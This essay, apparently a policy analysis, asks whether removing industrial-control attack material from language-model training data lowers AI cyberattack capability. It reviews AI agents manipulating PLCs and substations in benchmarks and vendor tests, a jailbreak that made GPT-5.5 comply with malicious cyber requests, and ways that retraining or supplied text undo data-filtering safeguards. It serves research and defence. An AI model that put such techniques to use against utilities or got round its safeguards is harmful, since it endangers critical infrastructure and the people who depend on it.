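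Contest puzzles are also easier than real investigations in that the players, unlike the managers of the Polish plant, know there is something to find. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues acknowledge this difference but still infer from the agent's speed that such systems could cut detection and response times for routine incidents by at least 30 to 40%. The contest didn't measure either time, so that estimate deserves little weight.

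### What specialists already have

The people who most need attack code can usually get it without a chatbot. Dragos and other security companies kept some of the most sensitive material on Triton and Industroyer for themselves or their customers. Dragos's website, *Your Partner in OT Cybersecurity*, advertises threat intelligence, detection software, response playbooks and an AI assistant for operational technology (OT). Nozomi Networks also sells threat intelligence. An analyst at one of these companies has better samples than any language model could have learned from the open internet, and colleagues who have seen the real attacks.

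Gaps in a general model's knowledge would affect specialists mainly through their tools, which vendors increasingly build on general models. According to Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026), OpenAI is working with more than 35 technology and cybersecurity services to put its models into their products.

A vendor could fill much of that gap by giving the model the vendor's own samples and reports at the time of use. This should work well when an analyst knows which old attack is relevant, but less well when the model has to find a resemblance that nobody thought to look for. Large vendors would therefore probably lose a little from filtering.

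Specialists without a vendor's resources would lose more, including university researchers, independent consultants, students, and response teams in countries that can't afford commercial intelligence. These specialists rely on public reports, code and models. A filter wouldn't remove anything from the internet, so they could still find a published exploit module and give it to the model, but they would have to know it existed.

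### The utility with no specialist

The stronger objection is that filtering might do the most harm to the tens of thousands of small utilities, which have the least expertise and so might gain the most from a general model trained on industrial control material. A large power company that gets a poor answer from a chatbot can ask an expert, but a town with one water operator may have nobody else to ask.

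Small operators have many uses for such a model. *OpenAI Pledges $1bn to Bring its AI Cybersecurity Tools* (Coker, 2026) quotes OpenAI's list, which includes reviewing old code, analysing suspicious activity, deciding which risks are most serious and testing fixes. *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats* (Alspach, 2026) adds an example from Victor Wieczorek of the security company GuidePoint. A town might depend on a system of which only a dozen exist in the world. No vendor would develop protection for so small a market, but an AI agent could make it cheap enough to build.

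Wieczorek's example is a good argument for capable models, but it doesn't count for much against this filter. If only twelve copies of a system exist, there is probably no public attack code for it. The agent would have to work from the manual, the control program and the equipment, none of which a narrow filter should affect.

The same is true of the attacks that small utilities have suffered. Doc McConnell, a former CISA official, told Alspach that much of what happens in OT "does not require anything particularly novel". A town operator mostly needs help checking whether a controller is exposed, changing its password, saving a copy of its program and practising how to run the pumps by hand. A model can explain all of this without having learned any exploits.

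Some questions fall in between, such as what to do when the pump controller has a new network address and no longer accepts the usual password. In July 2026 those were signs of an attack on American water utilities. A model trained on reports of the campaign could advise the operator to call for help rather than assume a contractor had made a mistake, so a filter that accidentally removed government advisories would do real damage here.

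Pretraining is a poor way to supply that knowledge about a recent campaign, though, because the reports a small utility needs most urgently are often too new to be in any training corpus, filtered or not. A model that finished pretraining in the spring would have no information about attacks in July unless it could search the web or someone gave it the advisory.

The loss to small utilities therefore depends mainly on the filter's accuracy. They would lose very little if it removed attack code but kept manuals, maintenance guides and advisories. If it also removed a noticeable share of texts on controller communication and diagnosis, operators with nobody else to ask would be among the first to suffer.

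A better model would also solve only part of their problem. Axios points out that many operators need more people who understand the physical systems they protect. Sabin (2026), in *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems*, notes that even testing or upgrading industrial equipment can interrupt an essential service. An inexperienced operator who follows a model's confident advice might stop a working pump.

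### Access for vetted defenders

If a few defenders do need more help than an ordinary model provides, a developer can offer it only to them. OpenAI and Anthropic have both built programmes like this for cybersecurity in general.

OpenAI began its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February 2026. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) acknowledges that restrictions meant to prevent harm had hindered people working in good faith, because a request to find a flaw looks much the same from a defender as from an attacker. Individuals could verify their identity to face fewer restrictions, while teams that wanted a more permissive model had to apply by invitation. Even trusted users could not create malware or carry out unauthorised tests.

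By April OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. According to its *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), the highest tiers would get GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version trained to refuse less often and to help analyse compiled programs for signs of malware. OpenAI started with vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers. It also warned that it might restrict customers whose use it couldn't see, such as those who ask it not to keep their data. This could be a problem for a utility with good reasons to keep its plant details private.

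In August OpenAI divided the programme, by then called Daybreak, into two tiers. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026) describes Daybreak Blue as the starting point for most defenders, who can use it to scan their own code, check patches and examine malware. Daybreak Red offers GPT-5.6-Cyber, which can also determine whether a newly found flaw can be exploited.

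On OpenAI's own test of advanced security requests, the public version of GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5%, Daybreak Blue 2% and GPT-5.6-Cyber 95%. A defender who passes only the first check therefore gets hardly any more help with the most sensitive work than a member of the public.

A plant that can shut down for maintenance only once or twice a year has to choose which patches are worth an outage, so it would help to know which flaws an attacker could really use. This won't matter to many water utilities, which have more basic things to fix. GPT-5.6-Cyber's developer trained it to refuse to look for weak points in systems that are in use. That restricts a small town more than a software company, because the town usually has only one water plant and can't test a copy the way the company can.

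Anthropic was more selective at first. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported in April that only about 40 organisations were getting access to Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic considered too dangerous to release widely. They were given access through Project Glasswing, in which organisations use the model to find flaws in important software. Digital Watch's *Anthropic expands AI cybersecurity programme for critical infrastructure* reports that the programme later grew from around 50 organisations by adding about 150 more, in more than 15 countries. In *Expanding Project Glasswing*, Anthropic says it intends to offer similar capabilities to many more organisations for specific defensive tasks.

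Anthropic's October 2026 programme, the Critical Infrastructure Defense Program, is its closest to industrial control. Anthropic (2026) says it will bring its models, engineers and threat research to the people who protect operational technology (OT) in power grids, water systems and transport networks. Utilities don't join directly. *Anthropic's plan to protect critical infrastructure* (Sabin, 2026) lists eleven founding partners that will use the models to find and fix weaknesses in their customers' systems. They include Dragos, Nozomi Networks, Accenture and the controller manufacturer Rockwell Automation.

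Working through such companies makes sense when specialists are scarce, because Dragos and Rockwell already know which changes might stop a plant, and Anthropic has only a few customers to vet. But a town benefits only if it is a partner's customer. Sabin adds that Anthropic hadn't said whether partners would get the models free or who would pay for the computing, and that it was unclear how partners would test fixes without disrupting service. Anthropic is starting with a small group of providers and calls this infrastructure "hard to defend in many ways that AI cannot fix" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic rolls out program for ‘long-term commitment’ to secure critical infrastructure*).

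### Who qualifies and who doesn't

Other schemes are meant to reach smaller operators. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* commits $1 billion to subsidised models, training and technical support for essential services. Coker reports that the scheme will start in the United States and cover water, electricity, local government, charities and banks. A pilot with the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, a body that helps thousands of American public organisations with security, will train an initial group from the public sector and water systems.

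StateScoop's *Anthropic launches $15M cyber defense program* describes a program for state, local and tribal governments, some of which have lost federal cybersecurity funding. Smaller governments can apply for up to $100,000 in credits, and the special districts that run power and water services may also be able to take part. If every recipient got the maximum, $15 million would cover 150 of them. Recipients get access to Anthropic's public models, but not to Mythos, its most capable model.

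Accenture, Dragos and the SANS Institute launched the Community Cyber Resilience Foundation in October 2026 to help utilities without specialists. Any American water, wastewater, electricity or gas utility with annual revenue below $100 million can apply. The three organisations have committed about $10 million in money and services, and will provide free security software, hardware, installation and training. The foundation builds on an earlier programme through which Dragos gives its software to more than 100 utilities.

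A town with no security staff would probably benefit more from this than from a model with fewer refusals, because someone comes and installs the equipment. It also introduces the town to the donors' products. The donors' interests overlap, since CyberScoop reports that Accenture agreed to buy a majority of Dragos for $3.25 billion.

The foundation has at most 500 places in its first phase, enough for one in a hundred of the 50,000 utilities under its revenue limit. Its budget is about $20,000 per place. Giving all 50,000 the same help would cost $1 billion, as much as OpenAI's whole commitment, which also has to cover other services and other countries.

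Access is patchier outside the United States. Glasswing has partners in several countries, and in September OpenAI offered Daybreak to the government of Ukraine to help protect civilian infrastructure. A utility would have to rely on public models if its country had no such agreement and it had no contract with one of the large vendors. So would many independent researchers and teachers, unless they qualified as individuals under OpenAI's scheme.

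Most small utilities therefore lack gated access, but they seldom need the material that a narrow filter would remove. Independent researchers and people who teach malware analysis have a stronger claim to it and may find it harder to qualify, because the newest programmes favour organisations that run or protect essential services. Although they are few compared with utilities, any estimate of the filter's harms should include the loss to them, since people like them found many of the flaws that manufacturers later fixed.

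### Giving back what the filter removed

The existing programmes work largely by relaxing refusals, so they wouldn't give these people knowledge that the model never learned. A developer that had filtered out industrial attack material would need another way to provide it to vetted users. It could train a separate version of the model on the removed documents, let the model read them at the time of use, or keep the knowledge in a component that it can remove for everyone else.

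OpenAI has shown that a separate version for security work is practical. GPT-5.6-Cyber is GPT-5.6 Sol with further training for advanced security work, and only Daybreak Red users can use it. Adding a few thousand industrial documents to that training would take little extra work. A developer without such a version could give vetted defenders a searchable collection of the removed texts, which would also let them see exactly what was filtered out of the ordinary model's training data.

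An open-weight developer has fewer options. It could publish a filtered model and give the removed documents only to defenders it trusts, who would then have to load them into the model or train it on them. Dragos or a national response team could do that, but a consultant working alone might not be able to, and the developer could not help by changing a setting on a server.

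## What AI models can do against industrial systems, and from what knowledge

A developer needs to give the removed documents back to defenders only if a model is noticeably worse at industrial attacks without them. The evidence that models depend on these documents is indirect. In 2026, university researchers, a government institute and security companies tested AI agents on industrial equipment, and attackers used AI against real controllers. These cases are fairly good evidence of what models can do, but much weaker evidence of where the ability comes from.

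A model that attacks a plant can draw on several kinds of knowledge. It may have learned attack material in training. It may also rely on engineering knowledge, such as how a protocol works or how a tank fills, or on general hacking skill that isn't specific to industrial systems. Someone can supply text or tools during the task, and the model can learn about the target by sending it requests and studying the replies. A narrow filter would remove only the attack material from the training data.

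### From network access to physical effect

The most detailed evidence comes from PLCBench, which Zhou and colleagues published in August 2026. The test begins after an intruder has reached a PLC over the network. The AI agent receives the controller's address, a description of the physical process, a harmful goal and readings of how the process is responding. It also has ordinary programming tools and public libraries for industrial protocols. It does not receive the name of the protocol, the control program or the list of which memory location runs which pump or valve. The agent has 100 actions and one hour.

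The controllers are real products from Siemens, Schneider Electric, Beckhoff and Mitsubishi, connected to four simulated processes. One process is a single tank much like the town's water tank. The others are a heater, a vessel in which level and temperature affect each other, and a set of four linked tanks. An agent succeeds only if it holds the process in the harmful state for 30 seconds, according to a recording it cannot alter. Five models each tried all 16 combinations of controller and process three times, for a total of 240 runs.

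| Stage | Runs that reached it, out of 240 |
|---|---|
| Found the service through which the controller communicates | 191 |
| Read valid data from the controller | 142 |
| Changed a value in the controller | 141 |
| Changed a value that the process uses | 137 |
| Kept the process in an abnormal state for 5 seconds | 115 |
| Held the full harmful state for 30 seconds | 75 |

About 31% of the runs succeeded. In most of the failures, the agent either never read any data (98 runs) or changed a value that mattered but could not produce the lasting effect (62 runs). Very few runs stopped between those two points, because an agent that could read from one of these controllers could nearly always write to it too.

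The late failures were mostly control engineering problems. With the single tank, the agent had to keep the level above 85%, but protective logic took over at 90%. The four linked tanks were harder because the agent had to overfill one and keep another about half full while water moved between them. On the Siemens and Schneider controllers, the four weaker models succeeded in 15 of 24 runs with the single tank but only 3 of 24 with the linked tanks.

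GPT 5.5 was by far the strongest model, with 38 successes in 48 runs. Gemini 3.5 Flash had 15, Kimi K2.7 nine, Sonnet 5 eight and DeepSeek V4 Pro five. Zhou and colleagues count a refusal as a failure, so these scores partly reflect how willing each model was to take part. But refusals probably don't explain most of the early failures. On the Beckhoff controller, 48 runs found the service but never read any data, and in 40 of those the agent used all 100 of its actions.

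Success also depended heavily on the make of controller. Agents read data from the Siemens controller in all 60 runs and from the Schneider one in 58, but in only 12 runs each from the Beckhoff and the Mitsubishi. Training data may be part of the reason, because there is probably far more public writing about Siemens equipment and Modbus, the protocol on the Schneider controller, than about the other two. But that writing includes manuals and code libraries as well as analyses of Stuxnet and FrostyGoop, so the pattern doesn't show which kind helped. Zhou and colleagues also caution that they tested each protocol on only one controller, so the cause might be something else about the device.

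Two variations on the test greatly improved the agents' results without giving them any attack material. In one, a software controller that used Modbus, a more familiar interface, replaced the four real controllers. The agents changed a relevant value in all 60 runs, though they reached the final goal in only 30. In the other, the experimenters gave the agents fuller readings from the process. Among runs in which the agent had changed a relevant value, the success rate rose from 44% to 64%.

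Zhou and colleagues conclude that a capable agent can now discover, while it works, much of the knowledge about a target that attackers once had to gather in advance. This weakens the case that models depend on accounts of earlier attacks, because a model that can learn by experiment needs them less. But experimenting was safer in this test, which had no operators and nothing that could break, than it would be at a real plant, where an operator or a monitoring system might notice some of the 38 actions GPT 5.5 typically needed to succeed.

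### Cooling Tower

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, uses a longer attack in its Cooling Tower test. The test is a simulated network, or cyber range, in which an attack on an industrial control system takes seven steps. Some steps involve ordinary IT systems, which PLCBench leaves out.

Early results were poor. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (Folkerts et al., 2026) compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. The newest averaged 1.2 to 1.4 completed steps, and no run completed more than three.

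Claude Mythos Preview also failed when AISI first tested it in April. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* says the model got stuck in the IT sections and warns against concluding that it is bad at attacking OT. GPT-5.5 had the same difficulty, according to the technology news site The Decoder. In May, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the whole range in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

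AISI's announcement does not describe the route the model took in those three attempts. The model may have worked out how the control system operated and sent it suitable commands, which would require industrial knowledge. Or it may have found a shortcut that its testers had not intended, for which general hacking skill might be enough. Knowing which route it took would help anyone designing a filter, since only the intended route tests whether a model can handle industrial equipment.

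The failures are easier to interpret. Two of the strongest models available in April failed at steps where industrial attack material would have helped little, so a model trained without it would probably have failed there too.

General hacking skill has also improved quickly. In February, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did better than that trend predicted. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) described results from the institute's hardest range, which has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Both models solved it in every run they completed, with their safeguards against cyber misuse switched off. GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. The success rate of three in ten on Cooling Tower therefore probably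 understates what the best current models could do there.

This progress could make the filter either less useful or more useful. If general skill can replace specialised knowledge, a smaller share of a model's ability will depend on industrial attack material as models improve. But if models now get through the office network easily, the industrial steps may become the main obstacle, and knowledge of past industrial attacks would matter more than it did in April. The published scores don't separate the industrial steps from the rest, so they can't settle the question.

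### Substations and the value of tools

*CritBench* (Keppler, Gstür and Hagenmeyer, 2026) does test industrial knowledge separately. It gives five models 81 tasks on electrical substations built to IEC 61850, an international standard for how protection and control devices describe themselves and exchange messages. The model reads configuration files in 30 tasks, analyses recorded network traffic in another 30, and must act on a simulated device in the remaining 21, for example by operating a circuit breaker.

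GPT-5.1 did best, getting 86.4% of the tasks right, while the much smaller GPT-5 nano got 43.3%. The three strongest models scored close to 100% on tasks such as listing the equipment in a substation. The researchers take this as a sign that models learned the standard's terms and file formats in training. But one of the sample prompts supplies some of that knowledge by explaining the standard's abbreviations for status, measurement and control.

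The models were much weaker when they had to change something on a live device. They often found the right part of the device but then tried to write to a value that only reports status. Much of this weakness disappeared when Keppler and colleagues gave them tools that handle the industrial protocols. GPT-5.1's score on the live tasks rose from 60% to 98%, and the score of Qwen3.5, an open-weight model, from 26% to 82%. Without the tools, the models relied mostly on typing general-purpose commands and guessing.

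Qwen3.5's training was the same in both conditions, so the whole gain came from the software tools it was given. Most of these tools do what an engineer's own programs do, such as reading a value or sending a command, but one can inject forged messages. An attacker with a filtered model could look for similar tools or write them from the protocol's documentation.

On the other hand, a package of this kind resembles what the makers of Pipedream built for themselves. A model that had learned from such code might write better tools unaided, and *CritBench* was not designed to detect that form of dependence. The benchmark also runs on emulated devices, so it doesn't show how models would handle the quirks of a manufacturer's real equipment.

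### Tests by security companies

Companies that sell security services have published more dramatic results. Booz Allen, a US consulting firm, ran eight attack scenarios in an isolated OT laboratory. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the AI models met every objective, navigated unfamiliar industrial systems and changed their approach when blocked. *Booz Allen tests reveal AI breached industrial controls in 16 minutes* (Daws, 2026) reports that the models also manipulated physical equipment. In one scenario, the attack started from a compromised device at the edge of the network and reached the control network in just over 16 minutes.

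Booz Allen benefits if plant owners worry about AI, and it designed both the laboratory and the objectives. Its findings are still plausible, since PLCBench and Cooling Tower support them. The perfect score is also a limitation. When models meet every objective, nobody can tell which of their abilities they needed, so a filtered model could lose an important ability and still score 100%.

Forescout, another security company, ran a narrower experiment that shows more about the knowledge involved. Its researchers used Claude to adapt an exploit that lets an attacker run code on one model of WAGO controller to work on another model (Kovacs, 2026, *Porting a PLC Exploit With AI Takes Hours and Hundreds of Dollars*). The work took hours, cost hundreds of dollars and left the controller permanently disabled.

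A ruined controller is a failed experiment for a researcher, but it might satisfy a saboteur, as it did the attackers who disabled controllers at wind and solar farms in Poland. But an attacker who wanted to take over a process and make it dangerous would need a controller that still worked.

*Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices* (Jones, 2026) presents the result as evidence that Claude could help hackers plan attacks on PLCs that water utilities and other industries use. That seems fair for a hacker in the same position as the researchers, who gave Claude their earlier exploit work during the task as a starting point.

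Forescout's experiment suggests that earlier exploits are useful to a model. This supports filtering them out of training data, but the case is weaker because the model can use exploits it hasn't seen in training if the user provides a copy. A filter would mainly hinder people who don't have a copy or don't know that a suitable exploit exists.

### What attackers have done with AI

Real attackers have so far achieved less than the laboratory tests suggest. In January 2026, intruders used AI to help them break into the IT systems of the water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, but their attempts on its control systems failed. Like the April results on Cooling Tower, this case shows AI helping with ordinary computers but doesn't show what it could have done with the pumps.

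The clearest account of AI in industrial attacks is *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (August 2026), a US government advisory from NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA. It describes attackers who look for poorly protected Siemens controllers in American factories, power and water systems, chemical plants and other sites. The attackers use AI to write scripts based on publicly available information, and they quickly revise the scripts when something doesn't work. Their targets include safety controllers.

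Many of the scripts build on the open-source snap7 library, and the attackers disguise them as ordinary monitoring programs. According to the agencies, the purpose is probably to study the sites, test techniques and prepare for later disruption. The agencies report no physical effect so far.

The agencies believe that AI has dramatically reduced the expertise and time needed to write such tools, but they give no measurements. They also do not identify the models the attackers used or explain how the attackers got past any refusals. Doing so may not have been difficult, since The Decoder reports that AISI's testers took six hours to develop a method that made GPT-5.5 comply with every malicious cyber request they tried, although OpenAI later updated its safeguards.

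A narrow filter would leave in the training data much of what these attackers relied on. It should keep snap7, manuals and government notices about known flaws, but it would remove published exploit code for those flaws. The AI models may well have learned from some of that code, since the attackers were developing exploits for known vulnerabilities. The advisory doesn't distinguish between these materials. Its conclusion refers to "accessible exploitation libraries", although snap7, the only library it names, is a legitimate engineering tool.

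### Where the knowledge came from

The table gives a rough judgement of the knowledge behind each case.

| Case | Supplied during the task | What the model had to contribute | Attack material learned in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLCBench | Protocol libraries, a description of the process and live readings | Engineering knowledge and patient experiment | Possibly helpful, but not obviously needed |
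| Cooling Tower | Access to the network | General hacking skill, and perhaps industrial knowledge | Irrelevant to the early failures, unknown for the successes |
| CritBench | Files, some explanations and, in some runs, protocol tools | Knowledge of a technical standard | Probably minor |
| Booz Allen | A foothold at the edge of the network, in at least one scenario | General hacking skill and some engineering knowledge | Unknown |
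| Forescout | Earlier exploit work | Skill in adapting code to another device | At least partly replaced by the supplied work |
| Siemens campaign | Public information and an open-source library | Skill in writing and revising scripts | Unknown, but plausible for known flaws |

General skill, engineering knowledge and the material they were given seem to explain most of what the models did. Attack material learned in training was not clearly the main factor in any case. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to remove a large danger by filtering out a small amount of training data.

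The tests leave out the tasks for which attack material would be most useful, so they do not show that dependence on it is low. In PLCBench, the best example, agents used the controllers' documented interfaces and did not need to exploit a flaw, so they had no use for exploit modules. Deceiving operators was central to Stuxnet, and Triton attacked a separate safety system, but PLCBench's simulated plants had neither operators nor such a system. A model that had learned from Langner's paper or from analyses of Triton would therefore have had little chance to benefit.

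A more realistic test might show that agents depend more on published accounts of earlier attacks. In such a test, an agent might have to overfill the town's water tank while an operator watched the screen and a separate safety controller could stop the pump. It would have to decide what the operator should see and how to deal with the safety controller. A clever agent might work this out from first principles, but the published accounts would give it a good start.

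A model's description of its own work is also a poor guide to what knowledge it used. An agent that mentions Stuxnet in its reasoning has evidently learned about Stuxnet, but it might have chosen the same action anyway. Other agents may use a technique learned from an analysis of Stuxnet without mentioning the malware. Quizzing a model about past attacks has the same weakness, since a model can recite the history of Industroyer but still be unable to open a circuit breaker.

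### Why none of these cases measures dependence

Measuring dependence takes two success rates, one with the target text in the training data and one without it:

dependence = (success with the text − success without the text) ÷ success with the text

If a model trained on the whole corpus succeeds in 40% of attacks and an otherwise identical model trained without the attack material succeeds in 30%, dependence is 25%. If the filtered model also succeeds in 40%, dependence is zero. The formula assumes that an attack never succeeds by accident. PLCBench meets that condition, because Zhou and colleagues checked that each process stayed out of danger for an hour when no agent interacted with it.

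Each test described here provides at most one of the two rates. The tests measure how well existing models perform, and outsiders generally don't know exactly what developers removed from those models' training data.

Comparing one existing model with another doesn't solve the problem. GPT 5.5 succeeded nearly eight times as often as DeepSeek V4 Pro on PLCBench, but the two differ in size, training data and post-training, and probably in how often they refuse. Any of these could account for the gap.

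Experiments that vary what the model receives during the task don't measure the effect of its training data either. *CritBench* compared runs with and without tools, and PLCBench compared basic with fuller readings. Both are sound tests of the value of tools and information, but neither changed the model's training. The US Department of Energy's Stormbreaker test system lets users change the instructions, prompts, skills, tools or environment one at a time and measure the effect, but training data is not among these variables. A utility or laboratory testing someone else's model can't change its training data anyway, so only an organisation that trains models can test the effect of doing so.

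### The missing experiment

In the basic design, a developer would train two models with the same architecture, amount of computation and post-training. One would learn from the full corpus, and the other from the same corpus with the attack material replaced by an equal amount of unrelated text. Both would then take the same industrial tests without internet access, so that neither could look up what the filter had removed.

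Post-training needs the same care as pretraining. Moonshot traced much of its model's hacking ability to security content it added after the original pretraining, and a few exercises with industrial exploits at that stage could restore knowledge that the filter had removed. Because a model that refuses more often could appear to know less, the developer would also have to measure how often each model refuses, or train both to comply inside the laboratory.

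Two models would show whether the filter as a whole makes a difference. A few more would show why:

| Removed from training | What the comparison would reveal |
|---|---|
| Nothing | The ability that the other models are measured against |
| Malware code and exploit modules | How much the model depends on working attack code |
| The same code and the detailed technical analyses | How much explanations of past attacks add |
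| All of that, plus protocol descriptions and control libraries | How much of the ability comes from engineering knowledge |
| An equal amount of ordinary industrial text, chosen at random | Whether any loss is specific to attack material |

Nobody would want to release the model trained without protocol descriptions, but it belongs in the experiment because it shows how much ability remains when a filter removes only attack code. If removing attack code lowered the success rate from 40% to 38%, and removing protocol descriptions as well lowered it to 15%, the narrower filter would have left most of the danger in place.

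The tests should cover different kinds of attack, because dependence is likely to vary between them. It should be greatest when the model has to exploit a known flaw in a particular controller without a copy of the published exploit. It may be close to zero when a controller accepts any well-formed command, a case PLCBench covers well. The developer would need to add tests with known flaws, separate safety systems and simulated operators, along with ordinary engineering tasks to measure how much the filter reduces useful abilities.

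The tests would be fairly quick to run. Detecting a drop from 40% to 30% with reasonable confidence takes about 350 independent runs for each model, or 700 to compare two models. PLCBench's 240 runs occupied its controllers for 118 hours. At that rate, 700 runs would take about 345 hours of controller time, which four controllers working at once could finish in less than four days. Detecting a drop from 40% to 35% would take about 1,500 runs for each model. In practice, both comparisons would need more runs, because repeated runs on the same controller and process tend to succeed or fail together.

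Training is the expensive part. Two models trained on identical text can still differ by chance, so a careful developer would train several pairs. Developers can afford this for small models, but probably not for the largest.

Small models may be too weak for a test that compares filtered and unfiltered versions. DeepSeek V4 Pro succeeded in only about 10% of its runs on PLCBench, and a model small enough to train several times might never succeed. If both versions score zero, the comparison can't show whether success depends on the filtered material. The best current models might pass every task, as they did in Booz Allen's laboratory, and then a real loss of knowledge wouldn't show up in the scores either.

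The developer could learn more from weak models by recording how far each run gets, as Zhou and colleagues did, instead of counting only complete successes. *CritBench* includes tasks easy enough for GPT-5 nano to score 43%, so a small model's score could rise or fall. But results from small models might not apply to large ones. A small model may need to have seen an attack described step by step, while a larger one can work out the same steps from a manual. If so, testing the small pair would overstate the filter's value for large models.

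A developer could save money by starting from a partly trained model whose corpus contained little or no industrial attack material. It would continue training two copies on ordinary text, adding the attack material to only one. Comparing them would measure what the material adds late in training, which may differ from what a model loses when the material is filtered out from the start. This would still estimate the filter's effect much more directly than any test of a finished model, and a developer considering the filter could do it before paying for a full training run.

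## What data filtering removes and how long the removal lasts

Nobody has compared models trained with and without industrial attack material, but researchers have made similar comparisons for biology, weapons and medicine. These experiments measure how much knowledge a filter removes and how hard it is to restore. Most used small models and removed broad subjects, so the results may not hold for a filter that removes only a few thousand documents about industrial controllers.

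### The biology filter, step by step

The most thorough experiment, by O'Brien and colleagues, filtered training data with a keyword search followed by a classifier. A language model extracted the keywords from 24,453 biology documents that might be relevant to weapons, and the search flagged any training document that contained at least two keywords. The classifier, trained on nearly 200,000 labelled examples, could then keep flagged documents that were harmless, such as ordinary biology lessons.

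The experiment compared several models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained from scratch on 550 billion tokens. One was trained on the unfiltered corpus, and another on the corpus without the documents that the keyword search caught. For a third, the classifier filtered only the last 50 billion tokens. Because the token count was the same for every model, filtering did not reduce the total amount of training.

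For most of the training, then, the data for both filtered models excluded every document the keyword search caught, or 8.42% of the total. The two-step industrial filter in the earlier error-rate example would remove about 0.002%. The best evidence that filtering works therefore comes from a filter that removed more than 4,000 times as large a share of documents as the proposed industrial filter would.

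To measure what the models had lost, O'Brien and colleagues used the multiple-choice biology questions from *The WMDP Benchmark*. A model that always picks the longest answer gets 46% of these right, so the researchers dropped the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. In a second version of the test, the model scored each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than chance on this version. On the ordinary multiple-choice version, they did worse than the unfiltered model but better than chance.

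The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered model on tests of general ability, which covered common-sense reasoning, reading comprehension and 53 academic subjects outside biology. These tests would probably not detect the loss of a specialised skill such as diagnosing a faulty controller.

### Retraining the model and supplying the text

O'Brien and colleagues then retrained the filtered models on the kind of biology text that had been filtered out, for 10,000 steps, or about 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this retraining more than ten times as long as models protected only by methods applied after pretraining. Retraining on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid the other methods but not the filtering. This matters for open-weight models because companies often retrain them for harmless reasons.

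The attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, which would rent for roughly $100. O'Brien and colleagues admit that 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms, and that someone able to run 100 steps can probably run thousands. They expect the shortage of good training text to be the greater obstacle, because creating the WMDP datasets and questions cost more than $200,000.

That obstacle is much lower for industrial attack code, because researchers and security companies have already written and published the material.

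An even easier way around the filter is to put the missing text in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and gave the models the relevant abstract with each question. The filtered models performed well, using facts from the abstracts that they had not learned in training.

Unlike filtering, circuit breaking, a form of unlearning that scrambles a model's internal processing of a chosen subject, left models struggling to answer even when the abstract was in the prompt. Combining it with filtering gave better protection than either alone, but no combination withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the text in the prompt. In industrial security, malware analysts need a model that can read the sample in the prompt, so circuit breaking would probably hinder them as much as it would attackers.

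O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the dangerous text could read it without a model's help. This reply is fair for facts, which a reader can use directly, but it is less convincing for code. Forescout's researchers already had their exploit, and Claude was still useful to them because it could adapt the exploit to another controller.

Modern models can also take in a lot of text at once. According to Kimi's announcement, K3.1 Pro has a context window of a million tokens, enough for dozens of long malware reports in one prompt. A model with a web search tool might find the reports itself, so the user would not need to know they existed. A company that runs its own model could block such searches, but the developer of an open-weight model could not.

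### A smaller effect at Anthropic

Anthropic's filter for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons had a more modest effect. Chen and colleagues trained pairs of medium-sized models, one on filtered text and one on unfiltered text. Filtering lowered accuracy on questions about these weapons from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the filter removed about a third of the model's advantage over guessing. Scores in general knowledge, prose and code did not fall significantly.

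The unfiltered model scored barely above chance, so the test could show only a small loss from filtering. A stronger model might have lost more, or it might have worked out more of the answers from ordinary science. Chen and colleagues did not test whether retraining or text in the prompt would restore the knowledge.

The classifier that did best in Chen and colleagues' preliminary tests was a large model with written instructions on what to flag. It was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so they tried it as a second check on documents that a cheaper classifier had flagged. A model trained on the filtered text knew slightly more about weapons than one trained without any filter. Chen and colleagues suspect that the preliminary tests were misleading because a language model had written the test documents, which differed from real web pages. A classifier for industrial control system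 attack code might also pass its tests and then fail on real data, and the developer would find out only by training a model on the filtered text.

### Removing single words, and the effect of size

Filters that work on individual tokens can remove more. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* describes two such methods. In one, the model reads the medical words in a document but does not learn to predict them. In the other, a placeholder replaces those words, so the model never sees them.

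The researchers tested replacing medical words and removing whole documents on models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They measured each effect by how much computation an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally badly. For the largest model, replacing words had the same effect as cutting computation to about 1/7,000, while removing documents had the same effect as cutting it to 1/30. Both effects grew with model size.

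Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues found a similar trend in models of up to 5 billion parameters in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026). They suggest that a small model mostly learns general features of language, which it can pick up from any text, while a larger model also learns the details of each subject and so loses more when those details are missing.

If this trend continued, filtering would work best on the models that cause the most concern. But *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* warns that the trend might reverse, because a very capable model could learn a dangerous subject from the few examples the filter misses, or from a few more in the prompt. The largest models in these experiments are hundreds of times smaller than Kimi K3.1 Pro, so the trend would have to continue far beyond the sizes tested to apply to current systems.

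The measure also favours filtering, because it tests how well a model predicts text on the removed subject. An attacker wants to make a plant's pump do the wrong thing, and a model might achieve that without being able to predict any of the code in a published exploit.

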